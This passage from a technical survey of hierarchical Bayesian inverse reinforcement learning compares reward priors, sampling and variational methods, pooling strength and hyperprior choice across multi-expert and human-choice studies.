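| (48, 1, 1) | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.03 | All tasks reward state 1 |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | Each task rewards mostly one state, but which one varies |
| (50, 50, 50) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.04 | All tasks reward the three states about equally |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 | Every division of the reward is equally likely |

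Under the parameters (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), a single state has more than nine tenths of the reward in about four tasks out of five. An observer who knows this cannot predict which state will have most of the reward in a new task, but weak evidence for one state is enough to make that state the likely one.

The hyperprior lets the observer learn which kind of population the tasks come from. Suppose (48, 1, 1) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) are equally probable at first, and the observer can see the rewards directly. If the first task has over nine tenths of its reward in state 1, the probability of (48, 1, 1) rises to 0.78. A second such task raises it to 0.93. But if the second task has over nine tenths of its reward in state 2, the probability falls to almost zero, because (48, 1, 1) almost never produces such a task. The observer would learn more slowly from demonstrations, which provide only indirect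 evidence of the rewards.

In one experiment, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew each Dirichlet parameter from Gamma(1, 10). Anyone copying this setting needs to know whether the 10 is a scale or a rate, because the two imply nearly opposite assumptions about how the tasks are related. If it is a scale, the parameters average 10 and tasks resemble each other fairly closely, whereas if it is a rate, they average 0.1 and most tasks concentrate their reward in a few states.

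A Dirichlet distribution makes the rewards of any two states negatively correlated, whatever its parameters, because the rewards must sum to one. It therefore cannot represent a tendency for tasks that reward cell 4 to also reward cell 5.

### A Gaussian population

A Gaussian population can express positive correlations, and it also allows penalties:

r_m ~ N(μ, K), with (μ, K) ~ η

The vector μ is the reward function of the average task. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix K measure how much each state's reward varies between tasks, and the off-diagonal entries measure how the rewards of two states vary together. If the entry for cells 4 and 5 is positive, evidence that an expert values cell 4 also raises the estimated reward of cell 5.

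This flexibility has two drawbacks. First, the scale of the reward is again undetermined, so the analyst has to fix c or choose its prior carefully. Second, K has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, which comes to 15 for the corridor and 3,321 for a grid with 81 cells. A handful of tasks cannot determine that many numbers, so analysts usually restrict K. The simplest choice is one variance σ² for all states and no correlations. Bajgar and colleagues, in their work on Q-based variational inference, use a Gaussian process, which computes each covariance from the similarity of the two situations. For a simulated lunar lander with eight state variables and four actions, their prior needs only 13 adjustable numbers: a length scale for each of twelve features and an overall standard deviation.

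### Penalising distance from the average task

With a single variance σ², the log posterior of all the rewards is

Σ_m [log P(d_m | r_m) − ‖r_m − μ‖²/(2σ²)] + constant

where ‖r_m − μ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two reward functions, state by state. Someone who wants only the most probable rewards, not the whole posterior, can maximise this expression. If μ is unknown and has a flat prior, its best value is the average of the current r_m. The procedure therefore fits each task to its own demonstrations while subtracting (λ/2)‖r_m − r̄‖², where r̄ is the average reward function and λ = 1/σ².

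Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this penalty, which they note corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Their objective adds the penalty to the log-likelihood, but the gradient below it has the minus sign that a prior requires. The gradient also averages over a task's demonstrations, whereas the objective sums over them. The sum is right for a fixed prior, because with an average the pull towards the other tasks would stay equally strong however many demonstrations a task had.

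Their experiment used a 9-by-9 grid with five types of ground: dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. The three tasks assigned the same rewards to dirt, grass and lava. Task A rewarded silver, task B gold, and task A+B both. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks and between 1 and 100 of the third. Its input did not include the types of ground, and it had to infer a separate reward for each cell.

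With the penalty, two demonstrations of the third task were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs. Separate fitting needed at least 50 demonstrations even in its best run, and several runs still had a negative total reward after 100. Complete pooling did well on A+B because a policy optimal for A or B is nearly optimal for A+B, but it never achieved a positive reward on A or B.

Gleave and Habryka used λ = 0.1, the best of three values they tried on the same grid, which favours their method somewhat. The advantage does not depend on this choice, though. With λ = 0.01 and λ = 1, results varied more between runs when there were few demonstrations, but 20 demonstrations were enough for near-optimal performance at all three settings. The size of the advantage is probably due more to the design of the tasks, which had the same rewards for three of the five types of ground.

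Maximising the log posterior over both σ and the rewards does not give a usable strength for the penalty. The constant in the log posterior contains −Mn log σ, which grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the best solution is always to make all the rewards identical and σ zero, whatever the experts did. Averaging over the rewards instead of maximising removes this problem, which is a good reason to compute the posterior where possible.

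The approach is also harder to apply when a neural network represents the reward. A small change in some of the network's parameters can alter the reward a lot, while a large change in others barely affects it, so similar parameters do not imply similar rewards. Gleave and Habryka tried instead to learn a starting network that adapts quickly to each new task. This failed on a driving task in which the goal changed sides at random, but the underlying single-task method was unreliable on that task even with 100 demonstrations.

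### Sampling from the prior

Gleave and Habryka chose a point estimate because they considered Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's inference problem intractable even for moderately large environments. The simplest algorithm for the full posterior shows why. It repeats three steps N times:

1. Draw the populations ψ and ξ from η.
2. For each task m, draw r_m from ψ and c_m from ξ, compute the softmax policy, and record the probability p_m that it assigns to the actions in d_m.
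3. Give the whole draw the weight p₁ × p₂ × ⋯ × p_M.

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives an approximate posterior. The estimated reward for task m is the weighted average of its N sampled rewards. Step 2 of the printed algorithm draws the rewards from ξ, the prior on policies, but the model requires ψ. This is apparently a slip, probably made because ξ stood for the reward prior in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis' single-expert paper.

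The problem comes from multiplying the probabilities in step 3. Suppose that one reward in 100 fits any given task reasonably well. With one task, 10,000 draws include about 100 good ones. With twenty tasks, a draw is useful only if all twenty rewards fit, which for a fixed population happens about once in 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ draws. An unknown population improves the odds, since some populations suit all the tasks. If one population in 1,000 gives each reward a one in ten chance of fitting, the odds are about 1 in 10²³, still far too low for this method to work.

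With fewer draws than this, the best-fitting draw usually receives almost all the weight, even if it fits poorly, and the estimated posterior is effectively a single random guess. The same problem occurs in particle filters, which use weighted draws to track a changing system. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (2008) analyses it for very large systems. According to the summary of the theory in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017), the largest weight tends to one as the number of observed quantities grows, unless the number of draws grows exponentially with it.

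Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the general rule that the method needs roughly exp(D) draws, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prior from the posterior, the average of log(posterior density/prior density) under the posterior. If the posterior is the prior restricted to a region holding one per cent of its probability, D is log 100, or about 4.6. For a fixed population, the divergences of separate tasks add up, so twenty such tasks give a total of about 92, and exp(92) is again about 10⁴⁰. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn that the variance observed in the sample is an unreliable check of convergence, so a run that has collapsed may look normal.

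Most of this cost is avoidable, because the tasks are independent once ψ is fixed. For known inverse temperatures,

P(d₁, …, d_M | ψ) = ∫ P(d₁ | r) ψ(r) dr × ⋯ × ∫ P(d_M | r) ψ(r) dr

One can estimate each integral from its own draws and then multiply the estimates. With 1,000 draws for each of the twenty tasks, about ten would fit each task, and each candidate population would require 20,000 draws in total. This is a lot of computation but feasible in a small environment.

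### Metropolis-Hastings

A Metropolis-Hastings sampler is a Markov chain that accepts each proposal with a probability that depends on how well the old and new values fit the prior and the data. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, working with a single expert, propose a new reward and inverse temperature directly from the prior. The prior then cancels from the comparison, and the acceptance probability is

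min{1, P(d | new r, new c)/P(d | old r, old c)}

Their printed algorithm divides each likelihood by the prior density before comparing them. Taken literally, this would remove the prior's effect, as if all values had been equally likely beforehand. The rewards in their experiments had a uniform prior, so the mistake would have affected only c.

With several tasks, the sampler must change one task's reward at a time. If it proposes twenty new rewards together, it has the same chance of success as the simple algorithm. If it proposes a new r₁ from the current ψ and leaves the other rewards alone, only d₁ affects whether the proposal is accepted, and about one proposal in 100 is good. After going through all the tasks, the sampler updates ψ using only the current rewards r₁, …, r_M, because the demonstrations carry no further information about ψ once the rewards are fixed. Expert 1's demonstration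 changes r₁, which changes ψ, which changes the proposals for r₂, so evidence from one expert affects what the sampler infers about another.

The chain can still get stuck. When ψ is narrow, each new reward has to be close to the population average, and rewards that are close together make a narrow ψ more probable. It is therefore advisable to run several chains from different starting points, including one with a wide population.

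Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared plain Monte Carlo with Metropolis-Hastings on a five-state chain, and a single Metropolis-Hastings chain did only slightly better. That problem is too small for the collapse to show clearly. With longer demonstrations, they found plain Monte Carlo very inefficient, because fewer draws from the prior fit a longer demonstration.

### The cost of planning

Evaluating a new c_m or a new ψ takes little compute, because the action values stay the same. Each new r_m takes much more, because it requires planning again. Samplers for several experts still replan in 2026. For example, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, which sorts experts into groups, runs a planning routine inside its reward updates.

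The 2024 method of Bajgar and colleagues, ValueWalk, avoids planning by proposing action values and computing the reward from them:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′, b) | s, a]

In the corridor, the value of "right" in cell 3 is 8.1 and the best value in cell 4 is 9, so the reward in cell 3 is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. This calculation requires looking only one step ahead. The sampler then evaluates the prior at this reward, with a correction for the change of variables, and the likelihood at the proposed action values. The simple formula also makes it easy to calculate the direction in which the posterior increases, which the sampler uses to make large moves that are still likely to be accepted.

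The table shows the seconds needed per effective sample on square grids. A chain usually needs many steps to produce an effective sample, which is as informative as one independent draw.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the reward, with planning | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| Guided changes to the reward, with planning | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

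At these speeds, drawing 1,000 effective samples for each of twenty tasks with 144 states would take about 57 days with random changes and planning, and a little over four hours with ValueWalk, not counting the time to update ψ.

The choice of prior limits which of these methods one can use. A Dirichlet prior requires rewards that sum to one, and freely proposed action values almost never produce such rewards. Under this prior, a method that proposes action values would reject practically every proposal unless the analyst redesigned it to keep the total fixed. A Gaussian prior avoids this problem because it gives some density to every reward function.

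### Q-based variational inference

Even without planning, sampling is slow in large environments. Variational inference replaces it with optimisation. The analyst picks a family of distributions and adjusts the parameters θ until the distribution is close to the posterior. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues combined this with deriving rewards from action values. A neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a set of coordinates for each action value. The action values have a joint Gaussian distribution, in which those with similar coordinates are highly correlated.

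Two approximations make the calculation fast. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian, but a method from 1961 by Charles Clark replaces it with a Gaussian whose mean and variance are approximately right. The distribution of the reward is then Gaussian too. The other approximation concerns the expert's choices when the action values are uncertain. For two actions whose values differ by Δ on average, with variance v, the probability of the better one is about

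1/(1 + exp(−cΔ/√(1 + 3c²v/π²)))

In cell 3 of the corridor, where Δ is 1.54 and c = 1, a standard deviation of 2 for the difference lowers the probability of stepping right from 0.82 to 0.74.

Training minimises

−Σ_t log p_θ(a_t | s_t) + KL(q_θ(r) ‖ P(r))

The sum measures how well the model predicts the expert's actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the approximate posterior q_θ moves away from the prior P.

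Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each, and used samples from ValueWalk as the reference. A well-calibrated 90 per cent interval should contain the true reward of a state nine times out of ten. The intervals from Q-based variational inference contained it in 90.1 per cent of cases, those from ValueWalk in 88.8 per cent, and those from AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps only a single estimate of each action value, in 52.1 per cent. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, policies based on the mean reward scored 70.8 with Q-based variational inference, 75.4 with ValueWalk and −22.2 with AVRIL.

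These results are good for the approximation but don't test the prior, because the learner knew c and its prior was the same Gaussian distribution that had generated the rewards. The method also learned to play the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders from raw images, scoring close to a strong method that infers no posterior. Training in the other experiments took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core.

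### Extending the objective to several experts

Q-based variational inference assumes one reward and one fixed prior. A hierarchical version needs a separate approximate posterior q_m for each reward, and another distribution q(ψ) for the population. If these are independent of each other, the objective becomes

Σ_m {−ℓ_m + E[KL(q_m(r_m) ‖ ψ)]} + KL(q(ψ) ‖ η)

Here ℓ_m is the log-probability of the actions in d_m, and the expectation E is over q(ψ). The population distribution replaces the fixed prior, so the method compares each expert's reward with a population learned from all the experts. The last term keeps the population close to what the hyperprior makes plausible. Without that term, and with a single best estimate of ψ, the method would be a form of empirical Bayes. Bajgar and colleagues do something similar within a single task, the lunar lander, where they adjust the prior's length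 scales and standard deviation during training.

Suppose ψ is Gaussian with mean μ and the same variance σ² for all n states, and q_m is Gaussian with mean r̂_m and covariance matrix K_m. The divergence for task m is then

½[‖r̂_m − μ‖²/σ² + tr(K_m)/σ² + n log σ² − log det K_m − n]

where tr(K_m) is the sum of the variances of the individual rewards. The first term is Gleave and Habryka's penalty with λ = 1/σ². The others account for the uncertainty that a point estimate ignores, and they make it possible to estimate σ² from the data. For given q_m and μ, its best value is the average, over all tasks and states, of the squared distance from μ plus the remaining variance. The objective no longer improves without limit as σ approaches zero, because −log det K_m grows as the individual posteriors narrow and offsets the gain. Complete pooling is still possible, but it has to explain the demonstrations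 nearly as well as separate rewards do.

Treating the q_m and q(ψ) as independent ignores the correlation between the rewards and the population in the true posterior. Approximations that do this tend to be overconfident, particularly about ψ when there are few experts. A comparison with a sampler on a small problem would show how serious the overconfidence is.

The inverse temperature c needs a similar extension. Bajgar and colleagues fix c in advance and leave estimating it to future work. When they tested wrong values, assuming too low a c was generally safer than assuming too high a c, and with few demonstrations a value below the true one gave the best results. Experts may differ in skill, so the hierarchical objective should include an approximate posterior for each c_m, with its own divergence from ξ, and a term comparing ξ with its hyperprior.

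## Setting how strongly to pool when demonstrations are few

The variance of a Gaussian population determines how strongly the other experts influence each expert's estimate. This influence is weak at almost any variance when demonstrations are long, but when they are short, the variance can affect the estimates more than the demonstrations do. The effect is easiest to see when each expert has only one unknown number.

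### The weight on an expert's own data

Let u_m be a number that describes expert m's preferences, for instance how much better it is for that expert to step right than left in cell 3 of the corridor. Suppose the u_m come from a Gaussian population with mean μ and variance τ² (the σ² of the previous section). The observer has n noisy measurements of each u_m, and each measurement has noise variance s². The average of expert m's measurements, ȳ_m, then has variance s²/n around u_m. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

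−n(ȳ_m − u_m)²/(2s²) − (u_m − μ)²/(2τ²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the most probable value, which for a Gaussian is also the posterior mean:

û_m = w ȳ_m + (1 − w) μ, with w = nτ²/(nτ² + s²)

The weight w on the expert's own data rises with the number of measurements and with the spread of the population, τ. At τ = 0, w is zero, which is complete pooling. As τ grows without limit, w approaches one, which is separate fitting.

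A reward function has many entries, so the weight becomes a matrix. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the standard formula, which in the notation used here is

posterior mean = (I − B_m) r̂_m + B_m μ, with B_m = (I + K X_m′X_m/s²)⁻¹

Here r̂_m is the estimate from expert m's data alone, and K is the population's covariance matrix. Each row of X_m corresponds to one observation and lists how much each reward contributed to that observation. If a reward contributed to no observation, its pooled estimate stays at the population mean unless it is correlated under K with a reward that did contribute.

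### Errors at different amounts of data

Take τ² = 1, s² = 4 and M = 20 experts, and suppose the analyst knows both variances but has to estimate μ from the measurements. The mean squared errors are:

- separate fitting: s²/n
- complete pooling: τ²(1 − 1/M) + s²/(nM)
- partial pooling: (s²/n) × [w + (1 − w)/M]

Under complete pooling, the first term comes from real differences between experts, so more measurements never reduce it. Under partial pooling, the 1/M term is the error due to not knowing μ.

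| Measurements per expert | Weight w | Separate fitting | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

With one measurement per expert, partial pooling has about a quarter of the error of separate fitting, but its error is only 17 per cent lower than that of complete pooling. With sixteen, complete pooling has almost five times the error of partial pooling, and separate fitting is nearly good enough. For any number of experts, complete pooling and separate fitting have equal error when each expert has n = s²/τ² measurements, which is four here.

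These figures assume that the analyst has the right τ. If the true value is 1 and the analyst assumes 3, the error of partial pooling at one measurement rises from 0.96 to 2.11. Assuming 1/3 raises it only to 1.10. At sixteen measurements the order reverses, with an error of 0.24 for an assumed τ of 3 and 0.49 for 1/3. Overestimating τ is therefore the greater concern when demonstrations are very short, and underestimating it is the greater concern when they are long.

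### Where a softmax expert departs from the formula

An expert's step is a choice, not a measurement with Gaussian noise. If u is c times the difference between the two action values, a softmax expert steps right with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The curvature of the log-likelihood, p(1 − p), measures the information about u in one step, so a step is worth roughly one Gaussian measurement of u with noise variance 1/[p(1 − p)]. For an indifferent expert, p = 1/2 and this variance is 4, the value of s² in the example.

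The noise variance is about 6.9 for the expert who steps right with probability 0.82 and about 24 for the one who does so with probability 0.96. A very reliable expert's steps show the direction of the preference clearly but reveal little about its strength. The right s² therefore depends on the number the analyst is trying to estimate.

The estimate from an expert's own data may also be infinite. If an expert has stepped right once and never stepped left, the likelihood keeps rising as u increases, so there is no finite ȳ_m to average with μ. The posterior mean still exists, and is 0.41 with a population mean of 0 and τ = 1.

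A more serious difference is that one step per expert is not enough to estimate the spread. Suppose that every expert takes one step from cell 3, and 70 per cent of them step right. Each expert might step right 70 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent of experts might always step right while the others never do. Every possible set of single steps has the same probability under both populations, so the observer could not tell them apart even with data from a million experts. The observer needs at least two steps by the same expert in comparable situations. With Gaussian measurements and a known s², by contrast, one measurement per expert is enough to estimate τ if there are many experts.

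Liu and Zhang note that, for single choices, the formula holds only approximately under a softmax likelihood, though its qualitative behaviour is the same. But in a demonstration, planning makes the action values a nonlinear function of the rewards, and an expert who walks straight to a goal visits each cell on the way only once. A 50-step demonstration may therefore provide very few measurements of any particular reward. The samplers of the previous section use the softmax likelihood directly, so they do not need the formula. It is best treated as a rough guide to how much they will pool.

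### Why a few experts reveal little about the spread

In the Gaussian model, the averages ȳ_m vary around μ with variance τ² + s²/n. The obvious way to estimate τ² is to take the sample variance of these averages and subtract s²/n. If the sample variance happens to be smaller than s²/n, the estimate is zero and the analyst pools completely. With τ² = 1 and s² = 4 as before, the probability of this is:

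| Number of experts | One measurement each | Sixteen measurements each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 18% |
| 5 | 48% | 6% |
| 20 | 29% | 0.01% |

With 20 experts and one measurement each, the estimate of τ² has a standard deviation of 1.6, which is larger than τ². Reducing that standard deviation to 0.5 would require 201 experts with one measurement each, or 14 experts with 16 each. If the total number of measurements is fixed, the best estimate of τ² comes from taking about s²/τ² measurements per expert, which is four here.

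Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains why the hyperprior matters so much here. As τ approaches zero, the likelihood approaches a positive number, so no amount of data can rule out that the groups are identical. A uniform prior on log τ has infinite mass near τ = 0 and therefore makes the posterior improper. As τ grows, the likelihood with M groups and unknown μ falls in proportion to 1/τ^(M−1), so a uniform prior on τ gives a proper posterior only with at least three groups.

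Gelman's example is a set of experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American university admission test, in eight schools. With a uniform prior on τ, the spread of the coaching effects between schools, the posterior for τ lay mostly below 20 points. An inverse-gamma prior on τ², then a popular choice, gave a lower estimate of τ and more shrinkage, because it concentrated τ between 0.5 and 5 and the data were too weak to outweigh it. When Gelman kept only three of the schools, the uniform prior left a long tail of implausibly large values. A half-Cauchy prior, with density proportional to 1/(τ² + A²) for positive τ, removed most of the tail. He set A to 25, somewhat above the spread he expected.

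Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior on τ unless there are fewer than about five groups, and expects the same reasoning to apply to nonlinear models, with some changes of detail. But for short demonstrations by softmax experts, this prior can give an improper posterior however many experts there are. This happens if no expert ever takes both actions in the same situation. The likelihood then does not fall to zero as τ grows, because a population of experts who each always choose the same action in a given situation fits such data well.

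### Simulating behaviour from the hyperprior

It is hard to judge directly whether a standard deviation of 1 or 10 is reasonable for a reward, but easier to judge behaviour. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates data from the model before fitting it and compares the simulated data with what is known about the field. The paper describes the prior in a hierarchical model as the belief that "people are not so dissimilar", and a simulation shows how dissimilar they would be under a given hyperprior.

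For several experts, the check has these steps:

1. Draw a population ψ from the hyperprior η, and inverse temperatures from their own population.
2. Draw M rewards from ψ and compute the softmax policies.
3. Simulate demonstrations of the same length as the real ones.
4. Compare the simulated experts, for example by counting how often two of them usually choose different actions in the same state.
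5. Repeat for many draws of ψ.

Suppose that the advantage of stepping right in cell 3, u_m, has a population mean of 1.54, as for an expert with c = 1 and a reward of 1 in cell 5. The spread then has these consequences:

| τ | Probability of stepping right, middle 95% of experts | Pairs of experts who usually step in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 to 0.87 | Almost none |
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.97 | 12% |
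| 10 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 49% |

A value of 10 describes a population divided into two opposed camps, with few experts in between, even though it may look like a cautious way to express ignorance. Someone studying commuters on one road would probably reject that assumption. The table also depends on c. If the spread of the rewards stays the same and c doubles, the spread of u_m doubles too, so an analyst has to check the priors for rewards and reliability together.

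The same test helps in choosing the form of the prior for τ. A half-Cauchy prior with A = 1 puts 6 per cent of its probability above 10. A half-normal prior with scale 1, the positive half of a Gaussian centred on zero, puts practically none there. A uniform prior from 0 to 100, which Gelman suggests as a proper alternative for the test scores, would put 90 per cent there if used for this problem.

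Advice on the choice has changed. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) argues for the half-Cauchy as a sensible default and against the inverse-gamma, whose density vanishes at zero, making it harder to conclude that the groups are nearly identical. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, favoured a half-normal with scale 1. For analysts who want only a point estimate, the post mentions gamma priors with shape 2, which keep the most probable τ away from zero.

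*Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) also uses the half-normal, because its design has at least 100 sites, which determine τ well, and the lighter tail makes sampling more stable. It describes the half-Cauchy as the common alternative when the data contain little information about τ. This advice is doubtful for short demonstrations, because the data cannot correct a τ that is too large, and that does more harm than a τ that is too small when each expert has few measurements. A half-normal whose scale comes from simulated behaviour seems the better choice.

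*Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) likewise recommends informative priors when there are few groups, but its own example shows how easily such priors can be set wrongly. An analyst thinks that the standard deviation is probably near 10, with anything from 5 to 20 plausible. The paper suggests an inverse-gamma prior on the variance, with its peak at 100 and a shape parameter of 3 or 4. It puts the middle 90 per cent of this prior at roughly 25 to 400. For a shape of 3, the correct range is 64 to 489, and the probability of a standard deviation below 5 is about 1 in 60,000. The prior therefore nearly excludes values close to 5, which the analyst had thought plausible. A few hundred simulated draws from the prior would have revealed the problem. The paper also recommends refitting with a different family of priors that has a similar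 centre. If the inferred rewards then change much, the demonstrations are too few to settle how strongly to pool.

### Tests on simulated demonstrations

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the effect of sharing on variants of a simple chain of states, with rewards drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. They divided a fixed total of 10 demonstrations among 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks. The gain from the hierarchical model increased with the number of tasks.

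They measured this gain against an imitator, which copies the demonstrator instead of inferring a reward. As the number of tasks rises from 1 to 10, the imitator's data for each task fall from ten demonstrations to one, so the gain would grow even if the hierarchical model did not improve at all. The Gaussian example with ten measurements in total has the same pattern:

| Tasks | Measurements per task | Error of separate fitting | Error of partial pooling |
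|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.12 |

Partial pooling gets worse as the number of measurements per group falls, but separate fitting gets worse much faster. The chain experiment is consistent with this, though it cannot separate the benefit of pooling from the benefit of inferring rewards at all.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's other test is the comparison with complete pooling described in the first section. As the number of tasks grew from 20 to 60, the hierarchical model improved while the single-reward model slowly got worse. The tasks were set in random environments, though another version of the paper describes them as variants of the chain. Their Dirichlet parameters came from the Gamma(1, 10) distribution discussed in the previous section. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also kept the number of tasks at 20 and varied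 the demonstrators' c from 2 to 8. The single-reward model already produced better policies than the demonstrators' own, and the hierarchical model's policies were clearly better still. They measured loss as the difference in value from the optimal policy, summed over all states and averaged over 100 runs, but the paper shows the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

The single-reward model slowly got worse as tasks were added. In the Gaussian example, the error of complete pooling is τ² + (s²/n − τ²)/M, which rises with the number of tasks M only if s²/n is smaller than τ². Separate fitting beats complete pooling under the same condition. If the approximation holds here, 50 steps were already enough for each task's own data to give a better estimate than a common average. A hierarchical model should then have only a small advantage over separate fits, but the experiment did not include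 separate fits with the same prior.

With sixteen measurements per task, the partial pooling formula gives almost no improvement between 20 and 60 tasks, from 0.2025 to 0.2008. But the formula treats the spread as known, whereas the hierarchical model had to estimate the whole population from the demonstrations. The model kept improving probably because its estimate of the population got better, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give the same explanation.

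Gleave and Habryka's grid experiment included separate fits, which did much worse than partial pooling. But with only three tasks, they could hardly have estimated the spread from the data.

### Tests on people's choices

All these demonstrators were simulated. The studies below used real people, but they concern single choices rather than sequences of actions. A person picks one option from a menu according to a softmax over the options' values, and each value is a weighted sum of the option's known features. The weights take the place of the reward function. Since no choice affects the next menu, there is no planning and no ambiguity from reward shaping.

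Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, used a survey in which each person made 16 choices between digital cameras, with the option of buying none. They inferred each person's weights for brand, price and other features from the first few choices and then predicted choices 13 to 16. They compared three methods:

- an individual fit for each person, with a weak Gaussian penalty of standard deviation 5;
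- a fixed Gaussian prior, with standard deviation 2 for most weights and 1 for price;
- a population prior learned from all the respondents.

The third method is a form of empirical Bayes. It begins with the fixed prior, computes an approximate posterior for each person and takes the average of these posteriors as the new prior:

ψ_new(r) = (1/M) Σ_m P(r | d_m, ψ_old)

It then repeats the process with the new prior. With few choices per person, the individual fits predicted badly and the fixed prior did best. The learned prior did best only with 9 to 12 choices per person.

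Individuals need help from the population most when they have few data, but the population must be learned from those same few data. Shen and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their procedure approaches the true population at a rate that depends on how much the data differ between populations. After one or two choices per person, very different populations can produce almost the same data, as with the single steps in the corridor. Empirical Bayes also ignores uncertainty about the population. A hierarchical model with an informative hyperprior might have combined the advantages of the fixed and learned priors, but the study did not test one.

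In simulations with 500 units each, a learned prior did almost as well as the true prior on a linear model with Gaussian noise. The mean squared error was 0.410 with the fixed prior, 0.034 with the learned prior and 0.033 with the true one. On a nonlinear predator-prey model, the errors were 0.569, 0.371 and 0.006, so the learned prior achieved only about a third of the possible gain. Inverse reinforcement learning is also nonlinear, so a learned prior may help less there than it did in the linear case.

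Liu and Zhang analysed real purchases of four yogurt brands by 98 consumers. They held out each consumer's last three purchases and scored the models by the average log-probability of the brand chosen. Complete pooling scored −1.153 and a hierarchical model with a Gaussian population scored −0.725, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.32 and 0.48. The hierarchical model's most probable brand was the one chosen in 74.5 per cent of cases, against 47.6 per cent for complete pooling.

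| Purchases per consumer | Consumers | Score of the hierarchical model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 31 | −1.010 | 62.4% |
| 11–20 | 33 | −0.816 | 68.7% |
| 21–40 | 21 | −0.440 | 88.9% |
| More than 40 | 13 | −0.279 | 94.9% |

The improvement down the table fits the shrinkage formula, since longer histories allow estimates more specific to each buyer. But frequent buyers may also be more loyal to one brand, so the table does not isolate the effect of having more data.

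The large gain over complete pooling shows that consumers differ, but it doesn't show that predicting one consumer's choices requires data from the others. Liu and Zhang also tested TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables that predicts from examples without further fitting. One version saw only the consumer's own earlier purchases, and it also scored −0.725. Even for consumers with 5 to 10 purchases, a version limited to their own history scored −1.003, slightly better than the hierarchical model, although Liu and Zhang picked this version as the best of many after seeing the results. A good general-purpose prior can apparently replace much of the information that other consumers' data provide. Liu and Zhang suspect that the Gaussian population distribution mainly hurts predictions for atypical consumers, because it pulls their estimates too far towards the average.

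*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest test of borrowing information across people. It uses data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each respondent has a weight for each of 18 features, such as being young, old or a doctor, and these weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution over the population. The models learned from eight judgements per respondent and predicted the next five, and the test was repeated as the number of respondents increased in steps from 4 to 128.

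Because the data per person stayed the same, any improvement had to come from other people's data. The hierarchical model's accuracy rose steadily with the number of respondents. Complete pooling also improved but was less accurate, and separate fitting did not improve, as expected. Eight yes-or-no judgements cannot determine 18 weights, so separate fitting was unlikely to do well here.

However, the hyperprior in this model is questionable. Kim and colleagues give the group's average weights a Gaussian prior with mean zero and the same covariance matrix as the variation between individuals. For a single weight, this means μ ~ N(0, τ²). If people in a group hardly differ on some feature, τ is small, so the prior also puts their average weight close to zero. A group that shares a strong preference, with μ = 5 and τ = 0.5, would lie ten standard deviations from the prior mean. The model can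 fit such a group more easily by overestimating the differences between its members, which weakens the pooling where people agree most. Giving μ its own variance would remove the problem.

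## Putting the prior on how close each expert is to optimal

A softmax policy models an expert's mistakes with a formula, and few analysts have an opinion about its inverse temperature. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore proposed a second model, the multitask policy optimality prior, which puts a prior on how much value an expert gives up compared with the best possible policy. For example, a taxi dispatcher may well believe that a certain driver rarely loses more than five minutes on a trip.

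### From actions to policies to rewards

The model first infers the expert's policy from its actions, without any reference to rewards. If p(π) is a prior over policies, the posterior is

p(π | d) ∝ p(π) × π(a₁ | s₁) ⋯ π(a_T | s_T)

Karlsson (2014) implemented the model in a master's thesis, *Learning to Play Games from Multiple Imperfect Teachers*, using a separate Dirichlet prior for the action probabilities in each state. Updating this prior only requires counting the expert's actions. If the prior is uniform and the expert steps right once from cell 3 of the corridor, the expected probability of "right" in cell 3 becomes 2/3, and the probabilities in the other cells stay the same.

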